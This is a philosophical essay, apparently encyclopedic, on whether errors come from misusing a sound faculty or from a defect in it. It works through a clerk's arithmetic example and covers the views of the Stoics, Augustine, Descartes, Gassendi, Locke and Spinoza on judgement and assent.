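# Error as misuse of a faculty or defect in it: theories of how rational agents go wrong

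## What it means to blame the use and not the faculty

A faculty is an agent's standing power to do a kind of thing, such as see, reason or judge. An agent errs when it judges falsely or acts in a way that fails the standard it is subject to. The fault may lie in the faculty, as when eyesight is poor or reasoning is unsound, or in the use, when the faculty was good enough but the agent used it badly. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, held that the fault in a false judgement lies in the act and not in the faculty, and philosophers still disagree about how far he was right. A similar dispute has arisen about AI systems, where a developer may blame a wrong answer on how someone phrased the question.

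People ordinarily use the word "mistake" for several different things, which a small example can distinguish. A clerk who has to multiply 27 by 14 for an invoice writes 368 instead of 378.

### Five causes of one wrong answer

Suppose a brain injury has damaged the clerk's memory for carried digits. When he works out 27 × 4, he carries a 1 instead of a 2, so he gets 98 instead of 108, and his total comes to 368. His faculty has a defect, a lasting fault that leaves it short of what a faculty of its kind should be. The wrong sum is a malfunction, a failure on one occasion to do what design or natural selection fitted the faculty to do, which philosophers call its proper function. A malfunction can also occur without a defect, as when a healthy clerk has a brief seizure halfway down the column, gets that sum wrong, and gets the next one right.

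A clerk who never learned to multiply might write 368 because it looks about right. He has a limitation rather than a defect, because he lacks a power that he was never due to have. What an agent is due to have is open to argument, though. Nobody is due the ability to multiply just by being born, but an employer may think that a clerk should have it.

In another version, the clerk multiplies correctly and writes down 108 and 270, but ink has spread over the 7, so he reads 270 as 260 and gets a total of 368. Bad conditions caused this error, and neither the clerk nor his arithmetic is at fault.

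The office may also have wanted speed. It needs two hundred rough totals before noon and will accept any figure within five per cent, so the clerk adds in his head, fast enough that he gets some carries wrong. His 368 is less than three per cent out, which is within the limit. Whoever set the procedure designed this trade-off, accepting some wrong figures to get the totals quickly.

Finally, suppose the clerk can multiply, the page is clean, he has the whole afternoon, and the office requires every clerk to work each sum twice before signing. He makes a carrying error and signs without checking. This is misuse, a wrong exercise of a sound faculty that the agent could have exercised rightly (an exercise is a single occasion on which an agent uses a faculty). The misuse is signing without checking, rather than the carrying error. Careful clerks make carrying errors too, which is why the office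 has its rule.

### Competence and performance

The example illustrates the distinction linguists draw between competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance, the use she makes of it in speaking and listening. A speaker who knows her language perfectly well still makes false starts and loses her thread mid-sentence. In a wider sense that also covers arithmetic, competence is what an agent has the underlying ability to do, and performance is what the agent does on a given occasion. The five clerks gave the same performance but differ in competence. An observer sees only performances and has to infer competence from them, and one wrong sum is weak evidence for that inference.

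The epistemologist Ernest Sosa divides competence further into its seat, its shape and its situation, as a review of his *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. A driver's skill has its seat in her brain, nervous system and body, and she keeps it while asleep or drunk. To drive well, she must also be in proper shape (awake, sober and alert) and in a proper situation, with a decent road surface and enough light. The injured clerk's trouble is in the seat, and the smudge is in the situation. An exhausted clerk would have a fault of shape, which is neither a lasting defect nor a feature of his surroundings.

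For Sosa, what counts as proper shape or situation depends on what a community cares about. People don't judge a driver's competence by how she would drive drunk or underwater. In an office whose ledgers are always blotted, reading through blots may be part of a clerk's competence, and misreading a smudged entry would then count against him.

The word "could" is ambiguous in a related way. J. L. Austin observed in *Ifs and Cans* that "he could have" can mean only that a person had the ability, only that he had the opportunity, or, in what Austin called the "all-in" sense, that he had both. A man without a copy of *Emma* could have read it in the sense of ability, and a poor tennis player facing an easy lob could have smashed it in the sense of opportunity. Later writers distinguish general from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example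 of a trained tennis player who keeps the general ability to serve when miles from any court, but also has the specific ability when standing at the line with ball and racquet. The clerk with the blotted page could multiply, but he lacked a fair opportunity to add up the right lines.

### Four conditions for a charge of misuse

To say that the clerk misused a sound faculty is to make a fairly demanding claim. It holds only if all of the following do:

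1. The faculty was sufficient for the right result.
2. The agent could have used it otherwise on that occasion.
3. There is a standard of right use.
4. The failure to meet that standard is the agent's own.

The injured clerk and the unschooled clerk can't be blamed for misusing their faculties, because those faculties were insufficient. The man who made a quick estimate had a sufficient faculty and could have worked more slowly, but he isn't to blame either, because the task required only an approximate answer by noon and he gave one.

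Whether an agent could have used a faculty differently depends partly on how much choice the task allows. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa gives the example of competition archery, where an archer has to shoot when her turn comes and cannot wait until she is less tired or more alert. If tiredness spoils the shot, it is hard to say that she misused her skill. The clerk with a free afternoon, by contrast, could have put the sum aside and come back to it.

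The hardest of these requirements to pin down is that the failure be the agent's own. The philosopher Gary Watson considered a related problem, how to tell a weak-willed drinker from a compulsive one when both drink against their better judgement. He compared each drinker with a norm of self-control. The weak-willed drinker falls short of reasonable and normal self-control, whereas the compulsive drinker has a desire that even a person with normal self-control could not resist. Watson argued that asking whether the weak-willed drinker could have resisted does not help, because given her weak will perhaps she could not. By the same standard, a clerk's failure is his own if he loses his place because people are chatting nearby, but not if he loses it because the building catches fire.

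Watson's answer implies that a person may be answerable for a failure she could not have avoided at the time, so long as she could have developed the self-control that others expect of her. Anyone who accepts it needs a loose reading of the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise, one that covers the years of practice before the occasion as well as the occasion itself.

### Why the counterfactual test is not enough

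We can check whether the faculty was sufficient and the agent had an alternative with a counterfactual test, in which we hold the faculty fixed and change only its use. If the agent would have succeeded by using the same faculty differently, the fault was in the use.

The clerk who signed without checking satisfies it, since he would very probably have got 378 if he had worked the sum again. Unfortunately, most of the others do too. The man making estimates would have got 378 by a slower method. The man with the blotted page would have got it by working out 27 × 10 again, though whether he should have done so depends on whether the figure looked doubtful. Even the clerk who never learned to multiply might have guessed 378, and if he can add, he could have added up fourteen 27s.

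The lucky guess shows a general weakness in the test, which Michael Smith tried to repair in *Rational Capacities*. He wanted to explain the difference between having a capacity without exercising it and lacking it, because we hold people responsible in the first case but not in the second. Hieronymi (2007) follows his argument step by step in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*. In the example, someone asks John a question he cannot answer during a philosophical discussion. In one version, Ignorant John goes home, reads some papers and learns the answer. In the other, the answer comes to Blanking John on the drive home, and he is dismayed not to have thought of it before. Smith wanted to explain in what sense Blanking John could have answered at the time and Ignorant John could not.

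We can't distinguish Blanking John from Ignorant John simply by how much would have had to be different for each to answer. If Blanking John blanked because an evil scientist had tampered with his brain, removing the scientist might be a larger change to the world than curing Ignorant John's ignorance. Smith therefore considered only the relevant properties of each man's brain, but then faced the problem of Fluky John, to whom the answer comes out of nowhere and who has no idea why. A very small change in an ignorant brain might produce a fluke like that. Smith concluded that no single possibility can establish a capacity. A capacity requires what he called "whole rafts of possibilities." John must get the answer right across many variations in the wording, content and timing of the question, and some common structure in him must explain why he does.

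We can test this in the clerk's case by giving him 27 × 15, then 28 × 14, then the original sum the next day in someone else's handwriting. If he is guessing, he will soon make a mistake. If he has memorized each answer separately, he will get them all right but still fail Smith's requirement, because his answers have no common source.

The raft is a good test of competence, but it does not show that the agent could have used the faculty rightly at the moment of error. On a traditional analysis, a person has an ability if she would succeed if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a problem case from Keith Lehrer, in which someone has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. Similarly, a clerk with a horror of rereading his own figures may be unable to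 look for a mistake that he would find if he looked. The encyclopedia also reports Randolph Clarke's objection to theories that treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. If something in place would prevent me from exercising a capacity, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it is not up to me whether I exercise the capacity, even if the capacity is intact.

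Hieronymi objects to Smith that possibility does not amount to control. If she had a heart attack, she would have had the capacity to avoid it in Smith's sense, because in a great many similar situations she does not have one, and the structure of her cardiovascular system explains why not. Yet nobody would infer that the heart attack was up to her. Blanking John is worse off, since on Smith's account only brain science could explain his failure, and he had no means of preventing it.

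An agent can also err without misusing a faculty. Austin imagines missing a very short putt that he is able to hole, even though he tries and conditions are good. Storrs-Fox takes the case to show that abilities are liable to fail, some more than others. Similarly, if the clerk works the sum twice with proper care and wrongly gets 368 both times, his competence may be sound and his use of it faultless.

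### Two senses of "user"

Misuse implies a user, and "user" is ambiguous. It may mean the agent who has the faculty, as when a clerk uses his own arithmetic, or another person who uses the agent as a tool, as when a manager uses the clerk.

An ordinary tool's only user is outside it, and Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, includes that user in her definition of malfunction. On her account, an artefact malfunctions when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function, in the conditions it was designed for, and it fails to perform that function. A car that will not start because it has no petrol has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer that fails to perform because a two-year-old is using it. The function must also be physically possible, so a perpetual motion machine's failure is not a malfunction. She attributes real malfunctions to causes such as badly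 chosen materials (a key of soft metal), defective materials (mortar with too much sand), defective design (the Ford Pinto's petrol tank, which exploded on impact) or damage (the wing of the space shuttle Columbia).

Suppose a manager asks the clerk for the rough totals that the clerk produced before noon, then prints one of them, 368, on an invoice as though it were exact. The manager has misused the estimate, but the clerk's arithmetic was sound and he used it as he should have. The complaint that "the clerk was misused" is true of him as a tool but doesn't imply that he was at fault as an agent.

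An operator's bad handling of a tool also does not prove that the tool is sound, since a two-year-old may be sitting at a computer that is also broken. Charges against the manager and the clerk therefore need separate evidence. One charge can also affect the other. If the manager took the sheet away before the clerk could check it, the clerk could not have done otherwise, and what looked like his misuse was the manager's.

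### Remedy, trust and blame

People want to know where the fault lay mainly because they have to decide what to do next. The right remedy and degree of trust differ for each of the five clerks.

| Why he wrote 368 | What would help | What to expect of his next sum |
|---|---|---|
| Brain injury | Treatment, or a calculator | The same trouble wherever there is a carry |
| Never learned to multiply | Teaching | Another guess, until someone teaches him |
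| Smudged figure | Better ink, or a fresh copy | A right answer if the page is clean |
| Quick estimate | Nothing, unless the office now wants exact figures | A figure a few per cent out at worst |
| Signed without checking | Supervision, or a reason to care | Usually right, with the odd slip left standing |

Misdiagnosing an error can lead to an ineffective remedy. Lessons do little for the injured man, and a reprimand does nothing for the man who read a 7 as a 6.

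Blame is less straightforward because people mean different things by it. Hieronymi argues that if blame is a kind of punishment, it seems fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid it, so the requirement that the person could have done otherwise must be strict. But blame may instead mean recognising that someone did not take other people properly into account, and treating that person differently as a result. In that case, she sees no reason why the person must have been able to do better at the time. She adds that people often reach adulthood greedy, touchy and shortsighted, and that others still make legitimate demands on them.

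The alternative is what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we stop resenting a person and regard him as someone to manage, cure or train. That seems right for the clerk with the brain injury. Hieronymi thinks we can adopt this attitude too early with people who are merely difficult, and so expect too little of them.

Her account of blame also reverses a common intuition about slips. She says that an offensive belief someone would not have held in most similar situations is a little fluky and need not have a lasting effect on how others treat that person, whereas a stable one should. It would then matter a good deal to an employer who is ten pounds short on the invoice whether the clerk forgot to check this once or never checks.

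## Error as misuse of the will: Augustine, Descartes and Locke

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, blamed error on the use of a faculty long before Descartes did. They divided judgement into two stages. In the first, a person has an impression, as when a stick looks bent or a noise sounds like thunder. In the second, the person either accepts the impression as true, which the Stoics called assent, or holds back. We do not choose how things appear to us, but the Stoics held that assent is up to us, and they traced error to the assent rather than the impression. Cicero reports that Zeno illustrated this with his hand, holding out an open palm for the impression, half closing his fingers for assent, and making a fist for a secure grasp of the truth.

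The biographer Diogenes Laertius tells how King Ptolemy of Egypt fooled Sphaerus, a later Stoic, with wax pomegranates. When the king announced that Sphaerus had assented to a false impression, Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to the claim that it was reasonable to think the fruit was real, which was true. On the Stoic view, a careful person should be able to give this answer. He can't stop wax from looking like fruit, but he can decide how much to accept based on the look. The Stoics also thought it a fault to assent to something true without securely grasping it, even if the guess turned out to be right.

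### Augustine's oar and his stylus

Augustine, a North African theologian writing in the decades around 400, applied a similar division to eyesight. He argued that the eye is not at fault when an oar looks bent in water, because water differs from air and the oar ought to look different in each. He compared the eye to a messenger who reports accurately, and said that someone who concludes that the water has broken the oar has judged the report badly.

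The example of the oar comes from *Of True Religion*, an early work in which Augustine makes the same point about tools. A Roman stylus had one end for writing and another for rubbing out. Augustine says that if a man tries to write with the wrong end, the stylus is no worse for it, and the man should blame his own action. If he stares at the midday sun and it dazzles him, neither the sun nor his eyes are bad, only the careless looking. Augustine adds that there would have been no harm if practice had made his eyes fit for so much light.

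Augustine was mainly concerned with sin, which he thought had to be voluntary. If sin overtook people against their will, like a fever, it would be unjust to punish them for it and pointless to censure or warn anyone. Even when the devil persuaded the first man to disobey, the man's own will consented, and Augustine says that he would not have been guilty if he had consented by necessity. Since people do sin, Augustine concludes that souls must have free choice. He infers free choice from the practice of blame, which it would justify, so his argument will not persuade anyone who suspects that the practice is unjust.

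Augustine still had to explain how a power that people use badly could be a good one. In the second book of *On Free Choice of the Will*, he sorts goods into three ranks. The virtues are the highest, and nobody can misuse them, because acting justly already means using something well. Bodily goods such as beauty are the lowest, because people can live rightly without them. Free will and the other powers of the soul rank in between, since people need them to live rightly but can misuse them. People do cruel and shameful things with their hands, he argues, yet a person without hands lacks something good, and the same holds for the will.

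If Augustine is right, a sound faculty can still be misused. That doesn't tell us which wrong acts come from misuse, because others may come from a defect in the faculty, as when a hand is crippled. To tell the two apart, we need an account of what goes wrong in the act itself.

### Descartes's problem

Descartes gave such an account in the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). By that stage of the book, he believes he has proved that God exists, made him and would never deceive him. His faculty of judging came from God, so he infers that it will never lead him into error, "provided I use it aright." (Descartes uses "judgement" both for this faculty and for what people do with it. Newman (2016), in *Judgment*, takes the fundamental sense to be the act of assenting or dissenting.)

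If every faculty Descartes has came from a perfect maker, it seems he ought never to go wrong, yet he knows that he does. His first answer is that he is finite. He stands between God and nothing, lacks many perfections, and has only a limited power to tell truth from error. On this view error is simply something missing, so God did not have to give him a special faculty for producing it.

Descartes finds this answer unsatisfactory because he thinks error is a privation. Medieval philosophers distinguished a privation, which is the lack of something a thing ought to have, from a negation, which is a mere absence. A stone's lack of sight is a negation, but a blind man's is a privation, because human beings ought to be able to see. Descartes's ignorance of most of the universe is a negation, since God never owed him a larger intellect. But when he judges falsely, he lacks some knowledge that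 it seems he ought to have had, and God, as a good craftsman, would not leave out something his work ought to have.

To clear God of blame, Descartes needs to find a privation that is not in anything God made. He briefly considers why God did not make him unable to err, then looks for the privation in his own acts.

### What the intellect does and what the will does

Descartes divides the work of judging between two faculties. The intellect, or understanding, supplies the ideas, and the will affirms them, denies them or does neither. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle had thought of judgement differently, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For them, to judge that snow is white is to affirm whiteness of snow, so that the judging puts the thought together. For Descartes, the intellect presents the whole thought that snow is white, and the will accepts or rejects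 it in a separate act. (Spinoza later rejected both accounts.)

Neither the intellect nor the will is faulty in itself. The intellect only presents ideas, and having an idea is not yet a mistake, since a person can think of a chimera without believing that chimeras exist. The intellect is limited, but its limits are only negations, meaning absences rather than defects. The will is as large as it could be. Descartes says he can conceive of a much greater understanding, memory or imagination than his own, but not of a greater will. God's will has far more knowledge and power behind it and extends to more things, but the bare ability to affirm or deny, pursue or avoid, is no greater in God than in Descartes.

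Descartes says he errs because his will has a wider range than his intellect and he doesn't keep it within the same limits. When he uses it to judge things he does not understand, nothing directs it towards the true or the good, so he easily chooses the false or the bad. *On Descartes' Notion of the Extensiveness of Intellect and Will* (2023) describes this as a "malalignment" between the two faculties. The term is useful because two faculties can be misaligned even when neither is defective.

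Descartes gives two examples from his own meditations. When he asked whether anything existed, he saw that he must exist, since he was asking. He could not help judging this to be true. No outside force compelled him; rather, a great clearness in his intellect produced a strong inclination in his will. He then asked whether his thinking nature was the same thing as his body or something different, but he had no reason to prefer either answer. He could affirm either one or make no judgement.

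Descartes says that indifference, the state of having no reason to favor one side over the other, is the lowest grade of freedom, even though it leaves him more options. The more clearly he sees reasons for one side, the more freely he chooses it. Cottingham, in *Cartesian Autonomy*, relates this to an older tradition, found in Anselm and Aquinas, in which the ability to sin is no part of freedom. On Cottingham's reading, people can choose either of two answers only when they do not know the reasons or their relative strength, and in human beings this ability is just "a recipe for error." Scholars disagree about how much control this leaves people over their judgments. Newman (2023), in *Defense of a Libertarian Interpretation of Descartes' Account of Judgment*, argues against the prevailing compatibilist reading, on which an assent can be free even if something determines it.

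### The rule of right use

Descartes thinks error comes from letting the will go beyond the intellect, so his rule is to make no judgement about anything he does not perceive clearly and distinctly. He calls a perception clear when it is present and open to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also sharply separate from everything else. He says he can never be deceived as long as he keeps to this rule.

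The rule concerns how a person judges, whatever the result. If Descartes affirms something he does not clearly perceive, he is deceived if it is false and right only by chance if it is true. He uses his freedom wrongly in both cases, because understanding ought to come before the decision of the will. The same applies to the clerk who signs an invoice without checking it. If he happened to carry the right digit this time and wrote the correct total of 378, his employer would lose nothing, but he would have misused his judgement as much as he did when he wrote 368.

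The clerk also helps to explain Descartes's claim that the privation is in the act and not in the faculty. The clerk read a figure, picked up a pen and signed his name, and none of these actions was wrong in itself. His fault was that he didn't check first. Because a check was due in that act, its absence is a privation in the act, not a defect in his ability to do arithmetic. Similarly, Descartes thinks that the ability to affirm is good, and that God, who sustains everything that happens, helps to produce each act of affirming without contributing to any fault in it. When Descartes errs, the act lacks the clear perception that should have come first, and that lack comes from him.

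This argument is better than it may look, because it does not depend on people having powerful minds. A person with a very limited intellect will have many questions he cannot answer, but he is never forced to answer them wrongly. As long as he can tell that he doesn't clearly see the answer, and can wait, he can avoid error. A person can be charged with misusing a faculty only if the faculty was sufficient and he had a real alternative, and the ability to suspend judgement meets both conditions.

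Descartes admits that he cannot always keep his mind fixed on one thought, but he thinks that by repeated meditation he can impress the rule on his memory, so that he recalls it whenever he needs it and acquires a habit of not erring. Watson's loose reading of "could have done otherwise" applies here, since a person who makes a hasty judgement today could have spent the past year learning not to.

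Descartes does not apply the rule to everything. Cottingham points out that people who acted only on clear and complete perception would be paralysed or would starve, and that Descartes had already conceded in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that daily life often requires action before the truth is clear. In an example Cottingham borrows from David Hume, nobody can establish by concentrating hard that the bread at supper is not poisonous. Descartes can still allow a person to eat it, and Sphaerus's reply suggests how, since the person need only accept that it is reasonable to think the bread safe.

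Descartes has more difficulty with cases where someone follows the rule and goes wrong anyway, like the careful clerk who works his sum twice and still gets the wrong answer. He cannot call this error blameless, because he holds that every clear and distinct perception is true, since it is something real and must come from God, who is no deceiver. The clerk must therefore have failed to perceive his sum clearly and distinctly, however careful he was. So the thesis that all false judgements are misuses of the will depends on God's guarantee that clear and distinct perceptions are true. Without that guarantee, Descartes still has a good account of careless error, but no reason to think that it covers all error.

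### Gassendi on the will's range

Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, wrote one of the sets of objections that Descartes published with the *Meditations*. He agreed that a judgement requires both intellect and will, but he denied that the will has the wider range. He argued that nobody can affirm, deny, pursue or avoid a thing without first having some idea of it, so the will cannot extend to anything beyond the intellect's range. If anything, Gassendi thought, the intellect has the wider range, because we sometimes make no judgement about a matter that we understand only obscurely, or one where we see equal reasons on both sides or none at all.

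According to Gassendi, error occurs when the will judges badly about things that the intellect perceives badly, and the main fault is in the intellect. Error is a mismatch between a judgement and its object, which arises because the intellect has presented the object wrongly. The will follows the intellect's perception, firmly if it seems clear and tentatively if it seems obscure. Gassendi therefore thought that people should work less on restraining the will and more on perceiving things more clearly.

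Descartes replied that whenever we go wrong, the will goes beyond what the intellect understands. Someone who judges that the mind is a very thin kind of body understands that a mind thinks and that a body takes up space, but does not understand that the same thing does both. He believes it because he always has and doesn't want to change his mind. A man who judges a poisoned apple to be nourishing understands that it smells and looks pleasant. He does not understand that it will do him good, but he wants to believe so. Descartes accepted that we always understand something about whatever we will, but held that we can want a great deal concerning an object while knowing very little about it.

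Gassendi and Descartes seem to have meant different things by the range of the intellect. Gassendi included every claim a person can think of, and in that sense he is right that the will can't go further, since nobody can affirm what he has never thought of. Descartes included only what a person clearly sees to be true, and the will obviously can go beyond that. A man can consider the claim that the apple is nourishing without seeing that it is true. Descartes needs only this second sense, and he would have been clearer if he had said that people can affirm more than they clearly perceive, instead of comparing the sizes of two faculties.

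Descartes and Gassendi still disagree about whether the will simply follows what the intellect shows it. Gassendi's own examples make his position harder to defend, because he says that people who understand something obscurely sometimes make no judgement about it, which is what Descartes asks of them. Gassendi would answer that these people are not holding back a judgement, because no judgement forms until some consideration favours one side. He also challenges Descartes's claim that a probable conjecture stops persuading us once we remind ourselves that it is only a conjecture. The reminder may just make us hold the same opinion more hesitantly.

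Descartes thought he had caught Gassendi in an inconsistency. Gassendi had said that people are better able to guard against persisting in error than against error itself. Descartes asked what makes them guard against it. If the will does so on its own, it can act without the intellect's direction after all. If the intellect directs it, then the intellect first led the will into a falsehood and later happened to change, and the will has guarded against nothing. This seems correct, but Gassendi could probably accept the second option. A clerk who rechecks a total because it suddenly strikes him as too low needs only that new thought to stop persisting in his error.

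Gassendi also raised a problem about how to apply the rule, which I think Descartes never properly answered. Everyone can agree to judge only what he clearly and distinctly perceives, but people are often wrong when they believe they perceive something as clearly as possible, so they need a way to tell clear perception from what merely seems clear. Descartes replied that he had given a fairly precise method for doing this, and that he expected readers who made little effort to shed their preconceptions to overlook it. But if the method is hard to apply, a person can sincerely try to follow the rule and break it without noticing. It would be strange to say he misused a will that he was doing his best to restrain.

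### Why Descartes made judgement an act of will

In his early *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes agreed with the Scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities and their successors, that judgement belongs to the intellect. By the *Meditations* he held that we judge with the will, but he never explained there why he had changed his mind. The change matters here because it makes a false judgement an act that someone can perform badly.

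The usual explanation is theological. Descartes needed to show that we, not God, are responsible for our errors, so he borrowed a defence from Aquinas or Augustine that cleared God of responsibility for sin, and extended it to false belief. For the defence to work, affirming had to be as voluntary as sinning.

Jayasekera raises three objections to this reading in *Responsibility in Descartes's Theory of Judgment*. First, Descartes could have protected God from blame for our errors without moving judgement to the will. Aquinas had distinguished acts the will performs itself, such as wishing, from acts it commands another power to carry out, such as walking. Descartes could have made judgement a commanded act of the intellect, which would still have been voluntary. Second, the standard reading makes his theory look ad hoc, as though he had devised it to solve one problem. Third, it fails to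 explain why the will matters earlier, in the First Meditation, where Descartes suspends all his former opinions. He could hardly have done that if judging were not already up to him.

She finds better evidence in *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet* (1648), Descartes's reply to his former supporter Henricus Regius. Descartes assigns judgement to the will there because judging requires an affirmation or denial as well as perception, and because we are often free to withhold assent even when we perceive the matter in question. Jayasekera argues that both reasons come from a general concern with responsibility, which Descartes connects with the will in two ways.

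The first connection is that only acts of will come from the mind alone. When I decide to look at a tree and then see it, my decision and the tree both help cause what I see, and my mind receives the sight from the tree. Nothing outside me supplies my assent in this way. Descartes wrote in 1638 that some bodily functions take place in a man without his performing them, and Jayasekera gives digestion and heartbeat as examples. The heart attack in Hieronymi's example plainly also happens in a person without his performing it, but on Descartes's theory a false judgement is something the person does.

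The second connection is that acts of will are free. Descartes says in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) that people deserve praise or blame because they act freely, through the will. Elsewhere in the work, in a passage Cottingham quotes, he observes that nobody praises an automaton for making the movements it was designed to make. We therefore deserve credit for judging well as much as blame for judging badly. On Jayasekera's reading, people are responsible for assenting to what they clearly perceive, and for either assenting to or withholding assent from what they do not. It then follows from the theory that God is not to blame for our errors, but that is not Descartes's motive for holding it.

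This also explains why a commanded act would not have been enough to make us responsible for our judgements. If the intellect judged on the will's orders, we would be responsible for giving the order but not for the judgement that followed, just as we may be responsible for trying to lift something but not for whether it moves. The argument works only if people are responsible only for their own volitions. Descartes seems to have believed this, but most of us don't, since we hold a man responsible for walking out of a meeting as well as for deciding to.

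Jayasekera mentions one other developed alternative to the standard reading, David Rosenthal's. Rosenthal argues that Descartes was responding to the difficulty of attributing judgements to a single, undifferentiated side of the mind. The content of a judgement seems to be a different sort of thing from the act of affirming it, since one person can affirm the same claim that another denies. In Rosenthal's view, Descartes divided judgement between two faculties to understand what a judgement is, regardless of who deserves the blame for it. Jayasekera objects that this accounts for the first reason in the *Comments*, that judging adds something to perceiving, but not for the second, that we are free to withhold assent.

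Her own reading covers both reasons, and I find it the most convincing of the three, although the evidence is uneven. The *Comments* passage does not mention responsibility. Some of the strongest texts that do, such as a letter to Queen Christina of Sweden and *The Passions of the Soul*, date from 1647 or later, several years after the *Meditations*. In the 1638 letter, Descartes attributes all of a person's thoughts to him, not acts of will in particular. The best support from around the time of the *Meditations* is a letter to Marin Mersenne of December 1640, in which Descartes says that if anything is absolutely in our power, it is the thoughts that come from our will and free choice.

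The choice between these readings affects how much of Descartes's position a modern reader can keep. On the standard reading, someone who does not need to excuse God for human error has no reason to think of judgement as an act of will. Rosenthal's reading gives that person a reason to separate affirming from understanding, but not to regard a wrong affirmation as anyone's fault. If Jayasekera is right, Descartes thought that a judgement is our own doing in a way that a perception is not, and one can believe that without any theology.

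### Locke's four causes of error

John Locke, writing half a century after the *Meditations*, also blamed error on assent, but his explanation of why people go wrong was much more ordinary. Book IV, chapter 20 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) is about what he calls wrong assent. Locke holds that people know only what they plainly see to be true, so error is a mistake of judgement, in which someone assents to what is not true, and never a fault in knowledge.

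Locke's standard of right use is less demanding than Descartes's. Most of what people have to believe is only probable, and Locke thinks their confidence in it should match the evidence. Descartes tells us to withhold judgment about anything we do not perceive clearly and distinctly, which would rule out many opinions that Locke permits. Like Descartes, though, Locke says that a person who reaches the truth without using his reason properly is right only by chance, and he doubts that this luck excuses the way the person got there.

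He then gives four reasons why people assent wrongly, some involving misuse and others incapacity.

Locke's first cause of error is lack of proofs. It affects labourers who spend their lives earning a living and have no time or means to gather evidence, and people whose governments keep them from inquiring freely. Their faculties may be good, but they lack the opportunity to inquire, so their error comes mostly from incapacity. But Locke does not excuse them entirely. He thinks everyone has some time to consider his soul and the truths of religion, and a man who neglects even those has misused whatever leisure he had.

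The second cause is inability to use the proofs. Some people have the evidence but cannot follow a long chain of reasoning in their heads or weigh conflicting testimony. Locke says that some can manage one syllogism, some two, and others just one step more. This is incapacity in the strict sense, whether it counts as a limitation or a defect. Descartes would reply that even someone who can manage only one syllogism can decline to judge a question that needs three, but this reply is fair only if the person can tell how many the question needs.

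In the third case, people lack the will to use the proofs. They have books, money and free time, but they avoid looking into things because they are lazy or fear that an honest inquiry would contradict opinions that suit them. Locke compares them to people who refuse to read a letter that may contain bad news, or who never add up their accounts because they suspect their finances are in poor shape. This is the only one of the four causes that counts as misuse without qualification.

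The last cause, which Locke calls wrong measures of probability, is more mixed. People have the evidence, are able to use it and do look at it, but they weigh it badly. Some rely on principles that adults taught them in childhood. Locke's example is an intelligent Catholic who has heard since he could first think that he must believe as his Church believes, and who accepts the doctrine of transubstantiation in spite of his senses. Some are attached to a received theory, like the professor who can't bear to see a newcomer overturn forty years of his authority. Others are swayed by passion. If twenty witnesses tell a man in love that his mistress is unfaithful, Locke says, three kind words from her will probably outweigh them all. And many adopt the opinions of their friends, their party or their country.

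The professor seems guilty of misuse, because he has the training to judge the new theory and a selfish reason not to. The Catholic's case is harder, because he never chose his first principle and he uses it to test everything else, so it is not obvious what would have led him to question it. The lover could perhaps set the witnesses' evidence aside until he is calmer, but a man with normal self-control might also fail to do that. Those who follow their neighbours may have no better evidence than their neighbours' agreement, which brings them close to the labourers in the first group.

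Locke also disagrees with Descartes about when the misuse happens. He thinks that a person who has examined a question and plainly sees that one side is more probable cannot refuse to believe it, and that assent is then no more in our power than knowledge is. But we can stop inquiring, or never start, and Locke places our freedom and our fault there. The man who will not open his account books may therefore believe exactly what the evidence he has supports, but he is at fault for deliberately avoiding the rest.

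## Error without a misuse of the will: Spinoza, Leibniz and Kant

Locke still gave the will some part in error, because people can refuse to look at the evidence. Baruch Spinoza, a Dutch philosopher of the generation after Descartes, gave it none. In the second part of his *Ethics*, published posthumously in 1677, he denies that assent is a separate act that a person could perform well or badly. He thinks people err because they know too little. Immanuel Kant, writing a century later, agreed that a person can err without a rash act of will. But he thought that a lack of knowledge explains only ignorance, so he looked for something that interferes with the understanding. Neither Spinoza nor Kant thought a false judgement showed that the mind is badly made.

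### Spinoza on ideas and affirmations

Spinoza replies to Descartes that there are only particular acts of understanding and particular acts of affirming or denying, not separate faculties of intellect and will that jointly produce judgments. "The will" is a general word for the acts of affirming or denying, and he says that it stands to this or that volition as stoniness stands to this or that stone. If Spinoza is right, saying that the will went too far does not explain a false belief, just as saying that stoniness made a stone hard does not explain its hardness.

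In proposition 49, Spinoza argues that an affirmation is not something a person adds to an idea. His example is the affirmation that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. No one can affirm this without the idea of a triangle. Spinoza says that no one can have the idea without the affirmation either, because having angles with that sum belongs to being a triangle. Since neither can exist or be conceived without the other, he concludes that the affirmation is nothing beyond the idea. He claims that this result holds for every affirmation because he picked the example at random.

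The triangle example is not typical. The sum of the angles follows from the nature of a triangle, but it does not follow from the nature of the sun that it is close to us. Many children also have some idea of a triangle before they learn anything about its angles. At most, the argument covers truths that follow from a full understanding of a thing, so it does not cover false beliefs.

Spinoza gives a better argument for the other cases in answer to an objection. A follower of Descartes could say that someone who imagines a winged horse is not deceived until she also accepts that it exists, so imagining and accepting must be different acts. Spinoza answers that to perceive a winged horse is already to affirm wings of a horse. He asks us to suppose a boy whose only idea is the image of a horse. Because he has no idea that counts against the horse, he will take it to be there and won't be able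 to doubt it. Adults who imagine winged horses don't believe in them because they have other ideas, about horses and about where they themselves are, that rule the horse out.

Descartes explained a person's acceptance of an idea by an act of will. For Spinoza acceptance is the default, so he has to explain why a person ever fails to accept an idea, and he does so by appealing to another idea. Psychologists have since run experiments to find out which of them was right. Spinoza's best evidence comes from dreams, in which we take nearly everything as real and, he says, nobody supposes that we are free to suspend judgement. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sleeping person may have lost some of her waking power to judge.

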